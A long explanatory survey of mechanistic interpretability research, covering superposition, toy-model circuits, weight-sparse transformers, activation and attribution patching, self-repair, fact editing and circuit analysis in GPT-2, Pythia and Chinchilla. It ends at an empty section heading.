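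Grouped-query attention saves memory by making several heads share their key and value matrices. In Llama-3.1-70B, eight heads share each pair. The algebra still holds for each head, but heads in the same group differ only in their query and output matrices. Changing a shared value alters all eight heads, which complicates any experiment meant to isolate one of them.

The changes to MLPs are a bigger problem. A neuron in a gated MLP takes the dot product of the residual stream with each of two directions, applies a non-linear function to one result, and multiplies that by the other result. If the result that skips the non-linear function changes sign, the neuron adds the opposite vector to the stream. An ordinary neuron can do this only very weakly, so one description of what activates it and one of its effect can be enough, but a gated neuron needs more than that.

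A mixture-of-experts model also selects which MLP weights to use for each token. The selected experts' outputs are still added together, but the terms in the sum vary from token to token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selects six of 384 experts, which allows about 4.3 trillion combinations in a single layer. A small change to the residual stream can replace one expert with another, so if a researcher ablates an attention head and the answer changes, the cause may be the missing information or the change of expert.

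These changes leave most of the attention algebra intact but make the MLPs, already the weak point of the analysis, harder to analyse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro mixes residual vectors, which alters the sum itself. A researcher could presumably record the mixing proportions and hold them fixed, as with attention weights, but in both cases the analysis would not explain how the model computes the fixed values.

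### Are features directions?

The individual numbers in the stream need not mean anything, so researchers usually look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 11 papers from 2023 that use the term and 447 from 2025. The weak form of the hypothesis is that some features are directions, and the strong form is that all of them are.

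The architecture gives some reason to expect transformers to represent information as directions in the residual stream. Every head and neuron starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which measures it along certain directions, so information stored this way is the easiest for later layers to use. The theoretical case is strongest at the last layer, where each token's score is itself a measurement along a direction. Lee and colleagues point out that the main proofs apply only to this layer, although people often cite them to support claims about the middle ones.

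Plenty of evidence supports the weak form. In one experiment, researchers trained a small GPT on records of Othello games and then used linear probes to find out what it represented about the board. Probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but probes that classified them as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99 percent in the fourth layer. The information was linear, but in terms that the researchers had not tried at first. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak form is hard to refute, and argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset.

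Several studies contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles, and three other models place numbers on a spiral. A circle is incompatible with a definition that gives each feature a single direction. But a looser definition could allow it, because it fits in a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, which linear methods can find.

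Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a clearer exception. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks stored each token at a different order of magnitude, somewhat as the number 7.35 stores three digits. Reading the 3 requires removing the 7 first, which no linear measurement can do. Edits based on this scheme swapped one stored token for another 83 percent of the time in the smallest network, while edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked.

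In the largest network, with 1,024 hidden units instead of 48, the linear edits worked every time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks use separate subspaces when they have enough room. This is mildly encouraging for people who study large models, but the task was tiny, and a language model has to store far more than nine tokens.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges a demanding version of the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. It still defends linear methods, because some features are close enough to directions for them to be useful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ on when two representations count as the same.

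Even if every feature were a direction, a model could have an enormous number of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when each feature is stored along a direction and can be recovered with a linear measurement, which the paper treats as separate conditions. This is possible because the directions can overlap slightly, as in the superposition hypothesis.

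Some evidence for the hypothesis also becomes less convincing as models get wider. Researchers have presented the fact that directions for unrelated concepts are almost perpendicular as a meaningful result. Lee and colleagues note that later work showed random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of zero, and the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.011 in the wider Llama-3.1-70B.

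### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if researchers knew the right units, they would still have to find which ones a circuit contains. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so finding a circuit depends on whether there is a much faster method than trying them all.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard it is to find circuits in MLPs. A typical problem is to find the smallest part of a network that gives the same output as the whole. They proved that many such problems are NP-hard or worse, which means that no method can solve every case efficiently unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is wrong. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder than finding one for a single input, because even checking a proposed circuit can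 take too long. Limiting the network's depth often doesn't make the problems easier, and for many of them neither does accepting an approximate answer.

These worst-case results show that any efficient method would fail on some networks, but not that networks trained on text are among them. Chip designers routinely solve large instances of satisfiability, the first problem proved NP-complete, because the instances that occur in practice have structure that a program can exploit. Trained models may have such structure too, though nobody has proved that they are easy cases. Adolfi and colleagues do not regard their results as a reason to stop trying to interpret trained models. The results apply to MLPs in any kind of model, so they give no reason to choose or avoid language models.

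Some less ambitious problems have efficient solutions. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one component needed to do so. A researcher can find one by removing components in any order until the output changes and then restoring the last one removed. The result may still contain many unnecessary components, and a different order of removal can produce a different circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated methods with provable guarantees, but most researchers still use methods without them and check the circuits by experiment.

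## Experiments on toy models: overlapping features and complete explanations

A researcher who finds a circuit in a large model has no correct answer to compare it with, but there can be one for a small enough network. Some experimenters design the network or its data so that they know the answer in advance, and others pick a task with so few possible inputs that they can run the network on all of them.

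Even researchers who care only about large models can use toy models to test their tools. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that researchers use to trace circuits in large language models. In a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit, the transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The resulting explanation matched the toy model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it. This error would be much harder to notice in a large model.

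Small networks also let researchers test a suspected cause in isolation. Before 2022, superposition was a popular guess about why so many neurons are polysemantic, but no one had clearly shown that it occurs in neural networks.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, provided one by training small networks to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each number in the list stands for a feature. It is zero when the feature is absent and a random value between 0 and 1 when the feature is present. The experimenters choose how often each feature is absent, which they call its sparsity, and how heavily errors on it count, which they call its importance. The network is two lines long:

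h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the shorter compressed list, and x′ is the restored version. Each column of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The bias b has one constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Without the ReLU, the best such a network can do is give each of the most important features a perpendicular direction of its own and drop the rest. The reason is visible in an approximate formula for its error, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i:

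error ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second, called interference, grows when the features' directions overlap, and in a linear network it always cancels the gain from representing an extra feature. The ReLU changes this by setting any negative interference to zero when only one feature is present, so that interference adds nothing to the second sum.

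Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

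Adjacent directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. If both have length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. The table gives the readings before the bias and the ReLU, for features that have the value 1 when present.

| Direction of the feature | Only the feature at 0° present | Features at 0° and 144° present |
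|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When one feature is present, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two neighbours. Only the true feature remains, at 0.69, and somewhat longer directions would bring it back to 1. When two non-neighbouring features are present, each lowers the other's reading by 0.81, and both raise the reading of the absent feature between them. After the same bias and ReLU, the output contains the absent feature, at 0.31, and neither of the two present features.

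A network can perform well despite mistakes like this only if they are rare. If each of the five features is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 8 percent of inputs. If each is present 1 percent of the time, that falls to 0.1 percent.

The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt. In the smallest case, a network has to store two features in a single number. It can drop one, or store one as a positive number and the other as a negative one. Suppose both matter equally and each is present with probability p. Dropping one gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both with no bias gives p²/3, because errors occur only when both are present. Storing both has the smaller error once p falls below 4/7, or about 57 percent. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, training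 ten networks for each combination. They found sharp boundaries between the regions where the networks dropped that feature, overlapped it with the first, or gave it the only dimension.

These results were a serious problem for anyone hoping to understand a network one neuron at a time. In the pentagon, the first of the two compressed numbers is positive for three features and negative for the other two. Someone who studied that number alone would find it polysemantic, with no single meaning to discover. Ablating it would damage every feature to some degree. If real networks work like this, researchers need to look for directions that combine many neurons.

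Elhage and colleagues partly attribute the scarcity of single-meaning neurons in language models to sparsity, since most tokens have nothing to do with, say, Martin Luther King. But they also note that most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, so sparsity alone can't explain why language models would have fewer of these neurons than image classifiers.

The experimenters also designed the data to have sparse features, and more of them than the model has dimensions. The experiment shows that superposition occurs under those conditions, but not how closely a language model meets them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues have since reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders. This suggests that researchers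 may have overestimated how much superposition occurs in real models.

### A transformer that adds by rotation

The superposition experiments explain how a network might store features, but the networks in them do very little with what they store. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a nearly complete account of a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

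Clocks work the same way with 12 in place of 113. At 9 o'clock the hour hand is at 270 degrees, and adding 5 hours turns it another 150 degrees, to 420. That is a full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. The transformer places its numbers around a circle and adds their angles, using five frequencies at once. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113.

The embedding matrix supplies the cosine and sine of the angles for the two inputs, a and b. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them to get the cosine and sine of the angle for the sum, using identities from school trigonometry:

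cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each of the five frequencies, the last weights give every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct, and then they add up the five scores. One frequency would not separate the candidates well. At k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

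Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. They therefore applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights leading from the MLP to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. Along those directions, the MLP's activations closely matched the cosines and sines that the formulas predict.

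They then replaced or removed parts of the network to test whether the formulas described what it was using. The table gives the loss, a measure of prediction error, after each change.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

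Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output makes the network worse than random guessing, while removing everything else, which the explanation omits, makes it slightly better on this task. The explanation still isn't exact. The simple formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well, and the predicted scores account for 95 percent of the variation in the real ones.

The account also helped explain a puzzle called grokking. The network quickly learned the pairs in its training data, but it gave correct answers for other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through that data. The improvement looked sudden from the network's answers alone. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for adding had formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on the other pairs stayed poor. The jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.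 However, the measurements couldn't predict when the jump would happen.

Modular addition was a favourable task because a few lines of trigonometry solve it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that exact analysis is harder for other modular arithmetic, since some operations have no such formula. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, notes that the Fourier transform is specific to modular addition. A researcher studying how a language model writes an apology has no known formula to look for.

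Even for modular addition, the mechanism a network learns depends on how it was trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms, though it argues that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still investigates why training produces these waves, in a two-layer network with no attention. Nanda and colleagues stress that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort for a network with one task and one circuit. Larger models have many circuits, and a researcher doesn't know beforehand where one ends and another begins.

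### Language models with most of their weights set to zero

OpenAI researchers have tried to find similarly complete explanations of models that predict text. Elhage and colleagues suggested that an ordinary network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train a network with few connections directly, using Python code as the training text.

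After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries in the residual stream, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many entries. A mixture-of-experts model isn't sparse in this sense, because almost none of its weights are zero.

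To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each one, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model with the same prediction error.

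One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Every number in this circuit could be written on a whiteboard, whereas the best-known circuits in GPT-2 small consist of whole attention heads.

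Another circuit led to a prediction about the model's mistakes. The model closes one list or two depending on the average of a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. In a long list, the brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average should fall and the model should close too few lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than a diagram, because nobody had used those failures to find it.

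The examples favor the method, though, because Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple. They explained each one by hand in about a day. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and some components that the simplified account omits have 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without starting from the task.

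Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and slow at handling scattered ones. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model improves this trade-off, but keeping the circuits understandable became difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to train an understandable frontier model this way, and suggest aiming for sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020.

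The method's value for existing models therefore depends on linking sparse models to dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", small learned maps that convert a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back, before every attention and MLP block. They then changed the part of a sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

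It is disputed whether the circuits are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes. Freezing a component's activation at its average is a fairly gentle test. A stricter test replaces the activation with values from unrelated text, and Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that their circuits had much more trouble passing it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's true computations.

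A more favourable follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, tests single weights instead of circuits. It uses a language model to write a short explanation of when a given weight matters, then checks it on new text. The explanations passed this test for 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and for 5 to 9 percent in two dense ones. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation that passes.

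### When several explanations fit

Researchers who disagree over faithfulness assume that there is one true account for a circuit to match. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One of their tasks was XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two descriptions agree on all four possible inputs, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which is right.

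Looking inside the network didn't settle the question either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they found several different parts of the same network that reproduced its behaviour without error. Each part had several valid interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. With modular addition, separate training runs led to separate mechanisms, whereas here a single network has many explanations that pass the usual tests, even though every weight is known.

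One response is to treat the explanations of XOR as valid descriptions of the same network at different levels of abstraction, as the commentary *paper spotlight is interpreting neural networks mathematically well defined* (2025) does. That may be enough for understanding XOR, but it is less satisfactory for finding out whether a model is deceiving its users if one valid explanation includes deception and another doesn't.

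Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. Two explanations could still fit equally well, but stricter tests should reduce the number of ties. For example, the explanation of modular addition had to agree with the network's weights, its activations and the effects of ablation. This rules out many other explanations that match the network's answers, though it doesn't prove that none remain.

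Researchers have since looked for the same problem in real language models, with mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but reports that circuits with different components carry out the same function. If so, the choice between them matters little for most purposes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also finds that circuits change with reasonable choices about how to do the analysis but, by contrast, reports that they are not interchangeable in function.

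*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) suggests that whether an answer has more than one circuit behind it varies from prompt to prompt. The study finds a small group of neurons behind an answer in language models from three families, then tests every subset of that group. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This comes closest to repeating the toy experiment in real models, but it covers only the neurons that an earlier search had picked out.

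## Interventions in trained language models: do explanations hold as models grow?

Researchers who study trained language models have no known circuit to check their explanations against, so they rely on interventions. The main one is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

### Patching one sentence

A model should finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find out which components pick the name, a researcher writes a second version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then tracks Mary's lead, meaning the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". With invented numbers, the procedure goes like this:

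1. Run the model on the original sentence and store every activation. Mary's lead is 3.
2. Run it on the altered sentence. The lead is −1, so the model now prefers "John".
3. Run the altered sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head at the last position with the output stored in step 1. Everything after that head computes as usual. The lead is 2.

The patch has recovered 3 of the 4 points that separate the two runs:

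(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75 percent

This head's output therefore carries much of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. The test can't detect anything the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The percentages for different heads also don't have to add up to 100, because if one head passes the information to another, patching either might restore 75 percent.

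The researcher can also do the reverse, inserting activations from the altered sentence into the original run and measuring how much the output worsens. The two methods can give different results. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one leaves it unchanged.

### The 26 heads in GPT-2 small

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. They built their examples from 15 templates. The right name's lead averaged 3.56, and a lead of that size makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3 percent of the time.

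They worked backward from the output using a refinement called path patching. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, but path patching holds the other heads fixed and measures a head's effect on one chosen target. This led them to 26 heads:

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record which token came just before |
| Induction | 4 | Use that record to detect that "John" has occurred before |
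| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect the repetition directly |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

GPT-2 small finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name and choosing the other. Its S-inhibition heads signal where the repeated name first occurred and which name it was. The model relies more on the position signal. Reversing that signal alone moved the correct name's lead over the repeated one from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal alone reduced it to 1.77.

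Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average from sentences containing three unrelated names. The lead was still 87 percent of the original. Each head in the circuit also made a measurable difference in at least one test. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the lead about as well, so doing so can't show that a circuit is complete.

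Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. The results agreed when the heads were a random set or all of one type. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the two leads up to 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the original lead. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

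The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model looks for a repeated name, mentioning Mary again in an extra sentence should confuse it. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent, whereas an extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

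A circuit can match the model's average lead and still get different sentences wrong than the model does. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applies a stricter standard by testing whether the published circuit reproduces the model's errors. It also searches for heads that would improve the agreement if added to the circuit.

### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail the task when they removed all three name movers. Its lead for the correct name over the wrong one fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. Researchers call this self-repair, so an important component can look useless when ablated.

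*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a small model to show why a null result is ambiguous. Suppose a component x normally carries the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is the contribution of a later component. Removing x might leave y unchanged for either of two reasons:

- Erasure: f is always −x. The output is always 0, so x never affected it.
- Self-repair: f is 0 while x works and becomes u when x is missing. The output is always u.

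The ablation gives the same result in both cases, but x produced the behavior only in the second. Checking whether y varies with the input distinguishes the two cases.

Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small and on text other than sentences about names. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it when they ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. One cause is the normalisation step, which can enlarge the other contributions when a researcher removes a head, even without a backup component. Small sets of neurons also cause some of the repair.

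Some apparent self-repair may come from components that were suppressing the correct answer. After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the negative name movers lowered the correct name's score less, and one of them began to raise it. These heads suppress a name that the model already predicts strongly, so they have less to suppress without the name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) investigates whether such heads can make a model appear to repair itself. Its experiments on GPT-2 small patch the outputs of two name movers at strengths from a quarter to four times the usual patch, producing a response curve instead of the single point an ordinary ablation gives.

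### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" to trace the recall of facts to MLPs in the middle layers. They then changed the facts there by editing the model's weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Such editing might seem a good way to confirm that researchers have found where a model recalls a fact.

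ROME treats an MLP's weight matrix W as a memory that maps a key k, which represents the subject, to a value Wk, which helps produce the answer. To replace "Seattle" with "Paris", one first finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". In simplified form, the new matrix is:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. A key perpendicular to k still gives its old value, so in the ideal case the edit leaves other facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues found that their edits carried over to new wordings and remained specific to the subject.

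Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object that a successful edit doesn't validate the location that patching identified, because editing other layers might work as well, and editing might not work better where the patching effect is stronger. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different architecture, summarizes their result as showing that the locations patching identifies are not necessarily the best ones to edit.

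Patching shows where information affects the answer in the existing model, while an edit only has to add something that later layers will use. A strong enough addition could override a fact that the model retrieved elsewhere. A successful edit is useful, but it is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact.

### The cost of patching everything

The example sentence has 15 tokens, counting the comma and a start-of-text token. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 runs, which is easy. A model with 5,120 heads and a 10,000-token prompt needs 51.2 million runs, and each run takes far more compute. Patching each neuron takes even more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. All these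 figures are for a single pair of prompts, and most studies average over many.

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. For an activation a, the estimated effect of inserting its value from the altered sentence into the original run is:

effect ≈ (a_altered − a_original) · gradient of the lead with respect to a

The gradient measures how fast the lead changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Researchers run the model once on each sentence to get the activations, then run one backward pass, as in training, to get the gradients for every component. They can then do real patching on the components with the largest estimates.

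The estimate assumes that the lead changes in a straight line from one activation to the other. Softmax often breaks this assumption. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's, so the first gets 99.75 percent of the attention. Raising the second score by 8 would cut the first position's share to 12 percent. But the curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only about 2 percentage points, to 98 percent.

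The estimate can also fail when effects cancel. Suppose a head raises the lead by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later components, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

In both cases the method misses a component that matters. Researchers can discover that the estimate overrated a component when they actually patch it, but they never patch the ones it left off the list. Kramár and colleagues correct the softmax error by recomputing the attention weights before using the gradient. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the estimate, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time. The corrected method outperformed the alternatives they tested on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, mostly on single pairs of prompts. They could also put an upper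 bound on the likely size of a missed effect by patching random groups of the remaining components.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring the reliability of each estimate and correcting the doubtful ones for curvature. Even so, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention, describes the reliability and completeness of automated circuit discovery in frontier models as an open question.

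### Induction heads and circuits at different sizes

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a simple test of how well it uses context. In models of many sizes, this gain rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A gain of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable.

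Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, formed in the same period. One-layer models can't form them and showed almost none of this improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the same thing, one-layer models improved too. This is better evidence than the timing alone. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement.

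Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. They acknowledge that something else, such as the model learning to combine its layers, might have caused both the formation of induction heads and the gain in in-context learning. Their case that induction heads produce most of that gain is therefore weaker for larger models.

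*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on a task that required learning artificial sequences from context. Without induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. One model is not enough to establish a trend, and this one may have had another mechanism or induction heads that the search missed.

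Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic comparison of whole circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which are convenient because all sizes had the same training data and 154 saved checkpoints each. For each of four tasks, including name completion and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, they used a gradient method at each checkpoint to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

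Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, regardless of model size, and the main steps of the name circuit recurred in every model that learned the task. Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, while others took its place. A list of heads can therefore go out of date during training even if the description of what they do together still holds.

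The circuits also differed between models. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, though the larger models' circuits did. Heads that suppress repeated names reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one in GPT-2 small, but helped Pythia choose correctly by suppressing the wrong name. Circuit size generally grew with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

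Tigges and colleagues skipped circuit analysis of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models because of the cost, although those two learned name completion more slowly than the mid-sized models. Small models could also do all four tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that circuits for simple tasks carry over across model sizes within one family, but it gives little evidence about abilities that only large models have.

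### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla turns the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the letter A, B, C or D, an ability that small models lacked. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 68 percent of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25 and 26 percent, about what guessing would give. The smaller models also failed an artificial version of the task that required no knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that they failed because such questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard.

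Chinchilla has 5,120 heads, with 64 in each of its 80 layers. Because output scores are sums, the researchers could calculate every component's direct contribution without a separate run for each. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80 percent of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen questions. These components make up less than 1 percent of the heads and MLPs, so the last stage of the process was small enough for people to study.

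In that stage, "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's score. They get information about the right answer from other heads, including one in layer 24 that attends to the answer's text. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions of the correct letter heads' queries and keys were enough to match their normal performance.

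Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these dimensions meant "nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the labels. New separators made little difference. But with random capital letters in place of A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to half of the loss, so the dimensions seem to represent partly the place in the list and partly the usual letters. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads hardly contributed. They expect such details to matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

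The study left much of the process unexplained. It did not examine how Chinchilla knows the answer, and it treated each MLP as a single unit. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them, possibly because later components compensated. The methods for locating important heads worked at 70 billion parameters, but determining what those heads represent was much harder.

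### Newer open-weight models

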